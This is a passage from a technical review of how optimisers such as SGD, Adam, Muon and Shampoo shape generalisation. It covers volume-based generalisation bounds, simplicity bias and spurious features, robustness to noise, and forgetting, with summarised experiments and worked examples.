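The total number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. If each weight in a network has two possible values, and setting 100 of them to particular values is enough to produce the true function whatever the others are, then p is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. About 1,480 examples then guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent with 99 per cent probability, even if the network has a billion other weights.

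Buzaglo and colleagues applied this kind of argument to neural networks in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). They assumed that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels and that a wider network, whose weights come from a finite set of values, fits them. The wide network can copy the teacher with a few of its units and ignore the rest. Many weights attached to the ignored units can then take any of the allowed values, so very many weight settings compute the teacher's function.

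Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher has zero volume there, because each copied weight would have to equal one precise number. They therefore let each copied weight vary within a small interval and show that the output barely changes. If the teacher has width w and depth d and the larger network has width W and depth D, the error rate of a random perfect fit is at most of order

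wdWD/n

ignoring logarithms and constants. With a teacher of width 10 and depth 3 and a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the network has roughly ten million weights.

The bound is much weaker when some labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of the labels are corrupted, Madhow and Wang guarantee an error rate of order Wε for a network of width W, given a suitable training set size. With a width of 100 and 5 per cent of labels corrupted, Wε is 5, which doesn't limit the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

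These theorems prove that networks can generalise without relying on the optimiser's bias if a small network can compute the true function. They don't compare random fits with trained ones, so they are compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD does better.

### Larger training sets

Guess and Check is impractical with more data, since random labels for 600 images in ten classes would all be right only once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoided this problem with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm walks randomly through weight space, changing a few weights at a time. The more common a combination of training and test accuracy appears to be, the less likely the algorithm is to accept a move to it. It adjusts these probabilities until it visits all combinations about equally often, then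 uses the size of each adjustment to estimate the volume of weight space that produces each combination.

They applied it to three small convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours. The table gives test accuracy for their base network. The random figure is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly. They trained the other networks using Adam with a method for two-valued weights, so the columns they label gradient descent and SGD are full-batch and small-batch Adam.

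| Data | Training images | Random perfect fit | Full-batch Adam | Small-batch Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, so the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. The advantage shrank for every network and data set when the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. The trend was less clear from 300 to 600 images, where the advantage grew in three of six cases with small batches.

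The conclusion also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. On MNIST, the base network's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch Adam with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so Adam's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that random fits catch up with Adam as the training set grows is therefore mixed, and 600 images is still a small training set.

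Full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons with small batches, so sampling noise can't explain why trained networks beat random ones here. (Both used the same learning rate, so this isn't a tuned comparison of batch sizes.)

The results on width differ from Peleg and Hein's. On MNIST, doubling the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random fits by 2.1 to 2.4 points and that of networks trained with full-batch Adam by only 0.5 to 0.9. These differences are small, but they suggest that the benefit of width doesn't always come from the optimiser.

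Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes with simulation methods from molecular dynamics and used larger training sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss was at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, though in one example SGD did better once the network was wide enough. An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), had also found much higher test accuracy in typical random fits than in typically trained networks, and the accuracy of the random fits rose with depth. Training set size may explain why these results differ from Peleg and Hein's, but the networks, tasks and sampling methods also differed. As recently as 2025, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*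 described whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks as an open question.

According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the hypothesis allows training to find a solution in a small region, as long as that region belongs to a large group of small regions with similar test loss and the group's combined volume is greater than that of any other group.

### Random search around a trained model

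Random search can work in very large networks if it starts from pretrained weights. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola made random changes to the weights of pretrained models, kept the versions that did best on a task and combined their answers by vote. For large models, this was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO. In small models, weights that improved on the original were too rare for random search to find.

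*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested the same idea on 18 models. Random changes to the weights produced better versions of 12 of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper attributes such successes to wide regions of nearby weights that bring out a particular behaviour. Among models where the search succeeded at least once, it found an improved version for 17 per cent of the model–behaviour pairs with the widest regions and for none of those with the narrowest.

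Volume therefore seems to matter in large language models too, at least near weights that already work well. But gradient-based training produced those starting weights, so these experiments can't show how much the pretraining optimiser contributed. A more informative test would pretrain the same model to the same loss with different optimisers and compare how often random weight changes improve each version.

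## From 2021: which features SGD, Adam and Muon learn

Norms, margins and sharpness describe a solution's weights, but we can learn little from them about which patterns in the data the network relies on. For example, photographs of ducks usually also show water, so a classifier could fit the training set using either the duck or the water. The water is a spurious feature if it predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is later used.

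Simplicity bias is a neural network's tendency to learn the simplest or most dominant predictive feature first, or to learn only that feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier findings. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained with SGD first make much the same predictions as the best linear model and only later use more complex features. Shah and colleagues (2020) constructed data sets on which SGD-trained networks relied on the simple feature even at the end of training, although a complex one predicted the label just as well. Researchers later studied whether Adam and Muon have the same bias.

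### Adam on images made of a feature and noise

Zou and colleagues (2021) studied a simple model of images, which *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* describes and extends. Each image has two patches. One contains the feature, a single pixel whose sign matches the label. The other contains random noise at scattered positions, plus a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same weights to both patches, so it can fit the training images by learning the feature or by memorising each image's noise. Zou and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent learns the feature and that full-batch Adam fits the noise, even with weight decay.

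To see why, suppose that each image's noise has 100 non-zero values with a standard deviation of 0.1, at positions that no other image uses, and ignore the activation function. In one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the network's response to the feature grows by about η, because every image contributes to it. Its response to one image's noise grows by only about η/n, where n is the number of training images, because only that image contributes.

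Full-batch Adam behaves much like sign descent here and moves every weight by about η. The response to the feature still grows by η, but the response to the noise now grows by about 8η, because 100 weights each move by η and each multiplies a noise value averaging 0.08 in size.

The network therefore fits the training images by memorising their noise. The faint reversed copy of the feature then pushes the feature's weight in the wrong direction. New images have different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help, and the test error is at least about 50 per cent even though the training error is zero.

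### Small batches change what Adam learns

With small batches, Adam's test error on nearly the same data is almost zero, and the 2025 paper explains why. If each epoch has 50 batches, the feature appears in all of them, so its weight moves in the same direction 50 times per epoch. Each image's noise appears in only one batch. In the other 49 steps, the only gradient on the weights for that noise comes from weight decay, which plain Adam treats as part of the gradient. Adam rescales this tiny gradient to full size, so weight decay soon erases the noise the network had memorised.

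AdamW applies weight decay separately, so the decay must be stronger to have this effect, but AdamW also works with stronger decay than Adam does. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, Adam's test error rose sharply when weight decay exceeded 0.05, while AdamW still worked well at 0.5.

The same researchers trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with both optimisers and found that test error rose sharply above a certain batch size. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The highest learning rate they tried was 0.0005, half of Adam's default, and large batches often need higher rates, so the large-batch networks may simply have trained less well.

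The design of the image model also gives gradient descent an advantage, because the useful feature occupies one pixel and the noise occupies many. An optimiser that moves all weights equally fast will do better on data where each useful feature is weak.

### Why gradient descent finds a straight boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues constructed a data set on which Adam's tendency to move all weights equally helps. They point out that the max-margin theorems can't explain the difference, because on a similar data set that a network can classify perfectly, the straight and the bent decision boundaries are each stationary points of both the l2 and the l-infinity margin problems.

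The data have two useful dimensions. In one setting, up to a change of scale, there is a negative cluster centred on (−5, 0) and two equally common positive clusters centred on (3, 4) and (3, −4). The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well. The second helps only through its absolute value, which a linear model can't use, because positive examples tend to lie far above or far below zero.

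The network has one layer of ReLU units, and each unit either adds its activity to the output or subtracts it. Vasudeva and colleagues analyse training on unlimited data with a linear loss, which weights every example equally, however well the network classifies it. For a unit that adds to the output, the downhill direction is the average of yx over all examples, with examples counted as zero if the unit is inactive on them.

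Suppose each cluster has a standard deviation of 4 in both directions and the unit's weights point along (1, 1). The unit is then active on 89 per cent of the upper positive cluster, 43 per cent of the lower one and 19 per cent of the negative cluster. The downhill direction is (1.49, 0.49).

Gradient descent therefore moves the first weight three times as far as the second, which turns the unit towards the first axis. Closer to that axis, the unit is active on more similar shares of the two positive clusters, so their second coordinates cancel more completely. At an angle of 10 degrees, the downhill direction is (1.65, 0.14). The unit ends up pointing along (1, 0), and units that subtract from the output end up along (−1, 0). Together, one unit of each kind gives

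max(x₁, 0) − max(−x₁, 0) = x₁

The decision boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0, and the network ignores the second coordinate.

### Why sign descent bends it

Sign descent turns both (1.49, 0.49) and (1.65, 0.14) into (1, 1). A unit that adds to the output therefore ends up along (1, 1) if it starts above the first axis and along (1, −1) if it starts below. If a unit subtracts from the output, its second weight moves towards zero, overshoots and then alternates in sign. Its first weight keeps growing in the negative direction, so the unit ends up along (−1, 0).

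With one unit along each of the two diagonal directions and two along (−1, 0), the output is

max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0) − 2max(−x₁, 0)

Near the boundary, this equals 3x₁ + |x₂|, so the boundary is bent. It lies further from the nearest cluster centre than the straight boundary does.

| Boundary | Distance from each positive centre | Distance from the negative centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: x₁ = 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
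| Sign descent: 3x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 4.11 | 4.74 |
| Best possible for tight clusters: 2x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that the bent boundary has a lower test error if the clusters are far enough apart relative to their spread. For round clusters, the proof requires the second coordinate of the positive centres to be at least 1.6 standard deviations from zero. But their proof that sign descent finds this boundary requires a distance of 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations, so no set of round clusters meets both conditions.

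This seems to be a gap in the proofs rather than in the effect. At 1.5 standard deviations, the straight boundary misclassifies 8.0 per cent of examples and the bent one at most 6.9 per cent.

Adam still found a bent boundary in experiments with the usual logistic loss, limited data and both of its running averages. Its test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was less bent than with the full batch, though still more bent than SGD's.

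### Tests on data with spurious features

Vasudeva and colleagues then tested whether Adam makes networks rely less on simple spurious features. In one task, a two-layer network had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, all the zeros had a small red patch in the corner, and all the ones and twos had a green patch. The test images had the colours swapped.

Networks trained with SGD and Adam to the same loss of 0.005 had test accuracies of 66.6 per cent and 86 per cent respectively. The SGD-trained network's predictions matched those of a linear model on 95.5 per cent of test images, compared with 84 per cent for Adam, so the SGD-trained network probably had a simpler decision boundary.

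In each image of the Dominoes data set, the bottom half shows a car or a truck and always determines the label, while the top half shows a zero or a one that matches the label 95 per cent of the time. The table gives ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of vehicle and digit that it classifies least accurately.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
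| Digit replaced by black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Complete images, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam did better on every test, but its 14.2 per cent accuracy is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so both networks relied mainly on the digit. The last row shows that their earlier layers had still learned a lot about the vehicles, and that Adam's had learned more. When the digit matched the label 99 per cent of the time, both optimisers' accuracy on complete images was close to zero.

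Vasudeva and colleagues also used four standard benchmarks, starting from pretrained networks. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the background behind a bird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and negation words often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of particular demographic groups correlate with toxicity.

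| Data set | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

The differences on the two image data sets are within the error bars. The differences on the two text data sets are large, but the tuning favoured Adam, because the researchers tried two learning rates for it on each task and only one for SGD. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also almost 11 points lower than Adam's, so SGD may have trained the network less well. The MultiNLI result is better evidence of a difference in features, because the average accuracies differed by only 1.6 points.

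The best-controlled comparison used artificial data with 50 binary inputs. The label always followed a complicated rule based on eight of the inputs, and one other input matched the label about 90 per cent of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and compared the networks at similar training loss. Test accuracy was 89.6 per cent with SGD and 97.9 per cent with Adam.

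Even here, much of the gap depended on the starting weights. With three other initialisations, SGD reached 95.0 to 96.1 per cent and Adam 97.3 to 98.1 per cent. Both optimisers learned the simple, spurious input early in training, so Adam's advantage on this task doesn't come from avoiding it at the start. Adam's network later relied on it much less, while SGD's kept relying on it.

### Muon learns features at the same time

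*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) argues that losing simplicity bias can also be a disadvantage. It starts with deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without activation functions between them. The features are the separate channels of the relationship between inputs and answers, and a singular value measures the strength of each.

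As in diagonal linear networks, weights that start near zero grow slowly at first under gradient descent. In a two-layer network, under standard simplifying assumptions, the learned strength θ of a feature with true strength λ follows

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

up to a change of time scale. Stronger features grow exponentially faster, so the network learns them one at a time. Between these stages, training slows down near saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some direction.

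Idealised Muon gives all channels of the gradient equal size, so every feature grows at the same rate until the network has learned it. The network therefore finishes learning weaker features first. For example, suppose two features have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.0001. Gradient descent with very small steps has learned only 0.14 per cent of the weak feature when it has learned half of the strong one, whereas idealised Muon has learned all of the weak feature when it has learned half of the strong one.

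Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that this makes Muon faster, because it avoids the slow stages near saddle points. But it also means that Muon skips the simpler solutions that gradient descent passes through.

### A faint pixel and a bright one

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences on MNIST. They added a pixel to every training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so that both the pixel and the handwriting predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs with batches of 64, using the best learning rate they found for each optimiser. They tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

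At the pixel's default intensity, SGD's final network relied more on the handwriting and Muon's relied more on the pixel. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on images without the pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD. They found a similar change when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images had the pixel and they tested on images where it indicated the wrong digit.

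A single pixel is, in the everyday sense, a simpler feature than handwriting, because a linear model can predict the label directly from it. But SGD favoured the handwriting when the pixel was faint. This suggests that how strong a feature is in the training data, as well as how simple it is, affects which feature SGD learns first.

These comparisons use the peak accuracy on each test set during training. Someone who didn't know about the spurious pixel would have no reason to stop training there, so the advantage in practice could be smaller. But after 100 epochs, the digit still influenced SGD's network more than the pixel did.

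### Rules that tasks share

Another of their experiments tested whether a network finds a rule that several tasks share. The experiment used seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers one to four, and seven output channels. The correct answer depended only on the number. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel.

SGD learned the shared rule and gave the right answers for all 49 combinations. Idealised Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others. Under SGD, the shared rule grows faster than separate rules for each combination because it gets gradients from every combination. Muon removes that advantage by equalising the gradient.

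A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It could also count in steps of −2 after training with SGD, but not after training with Muon, Adam or AdamW.

This second result is fragile, because SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers used cross-entropy loss, normalised the activity of each layer or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have. Most language models use all three, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether Muon makes them worse at finding shared rules.

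### Small-batch noise can restore the order

Dragutinović and colleagues' theory of Muon assumes full-batch training. In October 2026, Jacobs and Burkholz showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small batches can make Muon learn features in order of strength again.

The mechanism is easiest to see in sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose the true gradients for two features are 0.2 and 0.1. Without noise, sign descent moves both by one unit per step. If the batch gradients have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the first has the right sign 57.9 per cent of the time and the second 54.0 per cent. Wrong steps cancel most of the right ones, so the average steps are 0.16 and 0.08. The feature with twice the gradient moves twice as far on average, as in gradient descent. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, the average steps would be 1.00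 and 0.95, and the size of the gradients would make almost no difference.

Idealised Muon does the same to the singular values of the gradient matrix. For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

again up to a change of time scale. With the two features from before, the network has learned about 18 per cent of the weak one when it has learned half of the strong one. This lies between the 0.14 per cent for gradient descent and the 100 per cent for noiseless Muon, so at this depth noise restores only part of the separation. In a network with L layers, √θ becomes θ raised to the power 1 − 1/L, and the features separate more clearly as L grows.

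The derivation assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction and whose variance is proportional to the loss. Real batch noise is stronger in some directions than others. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this could explain why features were learned in a clearer sequence in actual training than their equation predicts for two layers. In that experiment, they reconstructed a 10-by-10 matrix from 2,000 examples. Idealised Muon learned the matrix's five features at the same time when it used the full batch, but one after another when each batch was a single example. Adding momentum didn't change this.

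Noise can also change the final solution. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal linear network on 40 examples with 100 features, only five of which mattered. Full-batch sign descent fitted the examples with many non-zero weights and predicted badly. Training on one example at a time, or adding random noise to the full-batch gradient, led to the correct sparse solution. With two layers, noise helped but didn't recover the solution exactly.

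### Larger networks and batch sizes

For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank. Like stable rank, it is high when a matrix has many singular values of similar size. They took a lower effective rank as a sign that the network had learned simpler features.

- On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained small vision transformers with batches of 128 to 16,384 images.
- On ImageNet, they used batches of 256 to 6,144. The effective rank of the product of two attention matrices rose by about 42 per cent over this range.
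- They trained a language model with 162 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, using batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences. The total effective rank rose by 0.6 per cent at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3 per cent when they raised the rate in proportion to the batch size.

Smaller batches gave lower effective ranks in all these experiments, but the change in the language model was tiny. Each experiment used the same number of epochs or tokens for every batch size, so networks trained with smaller batches received more updates. The extra updates could affect the rank without changing the order in which the network learned its features. These measurements are therefore only indirect evidence that sequential learning returns in large networks.

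In the MNIST experiment, Muon still relied heavily on the spurious pixel with batches of 64, so a moderately small batch may not be enough. The noise has to be strong compared with the gradient, but early in training many images may give similar gradients, which would keep the noise relatively weak. Momentum could also weaken the noise by averaging gradients over many batches.

### When learning the dominant feature helps

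A small calculation shows how the same preference can help or harm. Suppose a linear model trains on one example that has one strong feature of size 2 and three weak features of size 1, and the correct answer is 1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent reaches (2, 1, 1, 1)/7 and sign descent reaches (1, 1, 1, 1)/5. Idealised Muon reaches the same solution as sign descent if the features lie on the diagonal of a matrix. In the table's new examples, the spurious features have changed sign but the correct answer is still positive.

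| Which features are spurious | New example | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong one | (−2, 1, 1, 1) | −0.14 (wrong) | 0.20 (right) |
| The three weak ones | (2, −1, −1, −1) | 0.14 (right) | −0.20 (wrong) |

Gradient descent relies more on the strong feature, so it does better when that feature is the reliable one. Sign descent gives the weak features more influence, which helps only if they are reliable.

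This explains why Vasudeva and colleagues found an advantage for Adam on coloured patches, while Dragutinović and colleagues found one for SGD on faint pixels. It also means neither optimiser is generally safer when the training data contain spurious features. Vasudeva and colleagues note that simplicity bias can help when new data resemble the training data.

For real data, we often don't know in advance which feature an optimiser will treat as dominant. If we suspect a particular spurious feature, the most direct test is to train a model with each optimiser and compare the models' accuracy on held-out examples where that feature predicts the wrong label.

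## From 2022: models with equal error that behave differently

Two models with the same test error can get different examples wrong, and Choi and colleagues' retest of Adam and SGD did not rule this out. Test error also doesn't measure how a model handles inputs unlike the test examples, or how it will change if training continues.

The one-unit network from the rescaling objection illustrates the last problem. It computes the same function with weights of (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). We then train both versions on a new example, x = 1 with a target output of 2, for one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. For this input, the first version now outputs 1.02 and the second 2.00.

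From 2022, several groups looked for such hidden differences in trained networks. To attribute a difference to the optimiser, we need to know whether each group matched the training loss, starting weights and tuning.

### Language models that transfer differently

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues studied models that learn to fill in hidden words. They generated the training text, for example from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained networks until they came close to that loss, then tested how well each transferred to another task. Usually they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activity.

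The lowest possible loss on text from the random grammar was 3.196. A transformer with 235 million parameters reached 3.204, and a second one reached 3.206 with an extra training objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. On a new task, identifying part of a sentence's grammatical structure, the first network was right 89.9 per cent of the time and the second 83.1 per cent. A linear classifier given the true word probabilities as input scored only 71.2 per cent, so predicting words perfectly doesn't guarantee a useful representation.

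Changes that were less artificial had similar effects. Accuracy on the new tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off. Larger models also did 2.0 to 6.9 points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

These differences were accompanied by differences in flatness, which Liu and colleagues measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. On another grammar task, the normally trained transformer had a sum of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 per cent, while the one with the extra objective had a sum of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2 per cent.

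They also proved that SGD with small steps keeps moving towards flatter solutions after it reaches the lowest loss. Hidden words are never fully predictable, so the gradients of single examples don't vanish there. Their variance in each direction equals the curvature in that direction. In the valley with loss ½S(y)x², SGD with one example per step therefore makes x fluctuate with a variance of about η/2, whatever the curvature. As at the edge of stability, the average slope along the valley, ½S′(y) times this variance, moves the weights towards lower curvature. Each step changes y by about

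−(η²/4)S′(y)

This drift is very slow. It takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², and using batches of B examples makes it B times slower.

The proof that flatness helps transfer covers only a toy case, in which a one-layer transformer fills in a missing bracket. The network can count opening and closing brackets with two units, or get the same answers from many random units. The counting solution is the flattest, and it also transfers to counting brackets in arbitrary strings.

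Liu and colleagues matched the loss closely but didn't compare update rules. Every network used the same AdamW recipe with batches of 4,096, while the theorem is about SGD. Models of different sizes also can't share starting weights, as checkpoints from one run do. Training with the extra objective shows that solutions with poor transfer exist at nearly the lowest loss, but it doesn't show that any ordinary optimiser ends at one. The rescaling objection also applies to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the link with flatness may not hold for other sets of networks.

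### Noise added to the test images

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) did compare update rules. They trained networks on seven image data sets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, then added random noise to the test images or made small changes chosen to cause errors (adversarial changes). The table shows some of the accuracies. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

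| Test images | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, unchanged | 89.44% | 89.75% | 89.77% |
| Imagenette, random noise | 67.23% | 29.05% | 28.28% |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 90.16% | 90.73% | 90.46% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 68.66% | 58.54% | 61.52% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial changes | 37.57% | 29.60% | 25.47% |
| SVHN, unchanged | 96.11% | 96.48% | 96.42% |
| SVHN, random noise | 93.81% | 91.46% | 91.87% |

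The optimisers were almost equally accurate on unchanged images. Averaged over random noise and two kinds of adversarial change, SGD's accuracy was 3.5 to 16.4 percentage points higher than Adam's, depending on the data set. These averages partly reflect the strength of the changes, which Ma and colleagues chose so that the gaps would be similar on each data set. With the weakest noise, the optimisers' accuracies were often within one percentage point of each other, and Adam's was sometimes higher.

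The researchers chose each optimiser's learning rate by its accuracy on unchanged held-out images and averaged the results over three random starting points. They used no weight decay and trained for 200 epochs instead of stopping at a fixed training loss. A different learning rate might have given nearly the same accuracy on unchanged images but a different sensitivity to noise, so the comparison is good evidence about tuned networks with similar test accuracy but doesn't fully isolate the effect of the update rule. Adding momentum to SGD made little difference, and SGD kept its advantage under stronger noise when the networks used batch normalisation.

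### Patterns that the training images barely contain

To explain the gap, Ma and colleagues split images into components of different frequencies. Low frequencies are smooth changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine, checkerboard-like details. Most of the variation in natural photographs is at low frequencies. The researchers removed more than half of the components from the training images, either those with the highest frequencies or the weakest ones. The networks still did well on the original test images, so the researchers call the removed components irrelevant.

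The training loss hardly depends on the irrelevant frequencies, so it does little to control how the network responds to them. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one of ten frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band harmed all the networks about equally. At higher frequencies, the effect on SGD-trained networks quickly fell towards zero, while networks trained with Adam or RMSProp could still lose a lot of accuracy.

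Sign descent can make a linear model sensitive to a pattern absent from its training images. Suppose the images have three pixels and are combinations of an even pattern (1, 1, 1) and a slope (1, 0, −1), with none of the fine pattern (1, −2, 1). Every gradient is then also a combination of the first two patterns. One possible gradient is (3, 1, −1), which contains none of the fine pattern because their dot product is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Its sign is (1, 1, −1), whose dot product with the fine pattern is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so a step of sign descent changes the model's response to that pattern. The training loss doesn't depend on this response, so nothing in the training data corrects it.

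Gradient descent never changes the response to the fine pattern, so the random response that the model starts with remains. Starting from zero weights would solve this for a linear model.

In a linear model that already fits the data exactly, an input change of length δ can add a squared error of up to δ² times the squared l2 norm of the weights. The extra response to the fine pattern increases this norm. But in the researchers' three-dimensional simulation, the worst-case error after sign descent was only about 15 per cent higher than after gradient descent. The linear analysis explains the direction of the effect in the networks much better than its size.

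For networks, they calculated an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input by multiplying the limits for the separate layers. SGD had the lowest limit on all seven data sets. On CIFAR-100, however, its limit was less than 4 per cent below Adam's, while its average accuracy on changed images was more than 10 points higher. The limit is loose, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it doesn't strongly support it either.

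Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did better when a dominant spurious feature became misleading, whereas here SGD did better when noise disturbed faint details. The findings are compatible because sign-like updates give weak features more influence. Anyone claiming that one optimiser is more robust therefore needs to specify what changes in the data.

### Learning one task after another

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should deliberately use the differences between optimisers. The architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser further limits which of those it can learn. They want researchers to design optimisers that favour useful properties, such as sparse weights or less forgetting, even if training becomes slower.

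Their first example is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task as it learns a new one. They compare standard optimisers with Shampoo, which rescales the gradient matrix as a whole instead of one coordinate at a time. (Without its memory of past gradients, Shampoo takes the same step UVᵀ as idealised Muon.) They suggest that such an optimiser avoids moving the weights unnecessarily, so each task uses fewer directions in the network's internal activity and disturbs the others less.

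In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer was trained on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. After training on all three, its average accuracy across them was higher with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW. The network trained with Shampoo also had hidden activity with a lower effective rank, meaning that the activity varied mainly along fewer directions.

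In each of ten repetitions, the three optimisers started from identical weights. The researchers tuned each optimiser's settings separately and stopped training on each version according to its test error, not at an equal training loss. Early stopping makes it less likely that poor learning of each task explains the final gap, but it doesn't make the networks equally good before forgetting begins.

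The other experiment trained networks on pairs of digits in sequence, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one epoch per pair. A network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. The Shampoo network's representations of different digits were also less similar to each other. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't prevent the forgetting, but the researchers compared only these two optimisers and didn't match their training loss.

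Pascanu and colleagues offer the experiments as illustrations, "more akin to thought experiments" than a contribution to method. We can't conclude from two small MNIST experiments that Shampoo generally reduces forgetting. The low-rank result concerns the network's activity on particular images, not its weights. It is therefore compatible with the finding that Muon, a closely related optimiser, tends to give weight matrices a higher stable rank than Adam does.

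### Building a preference into the update

Their second example starts from Powerpropagation, an existing method that encourages sparse networks by replacing each weight with a power of another parameter. Pascanu and colleagues suggest leaving the network as it is and instead multiplying each weight's gradient by |w|^β, where β is positive. With β = 1 and equal gradients, a weight of 1 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.01. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and many can be set to zero after training.

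With very small steps and β = 1, this is how the products uⱼvⱼ grow in a diagonal linear network whose paired weights are equal. So either the architecture or the update rule can produce the same preference for sparse solutions.

Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that this is also an objection to their position, because if changing the parameters can produce the same bias, researchers could fix the optimiser and work only on the architecture. They reply that some biases may be easier to build into an optimiser, and that someone adapting a large pretrained model often can't change its architecture but can choose how to train it further. They also consider whether models should learn everything from data, without built-in preferences. They answer that every training method already has some preferences, so it is better to understand them.

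### Forecasts with nearly the same error

*Same Error, Different Function* is the most carefully controlled of these comparisons. The researchers trained four kinds of network (fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer) to predict how much S&P 500 stock prices would move the next day, using data from the previous 100 days. They trained each kind with each of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each of the 12 combinations, and repeated each combination 13 times.

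On 564,795 held-out observations, only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly in average error. A simple linear model with hand-picked averages of past volatility had a lower error than every combination.

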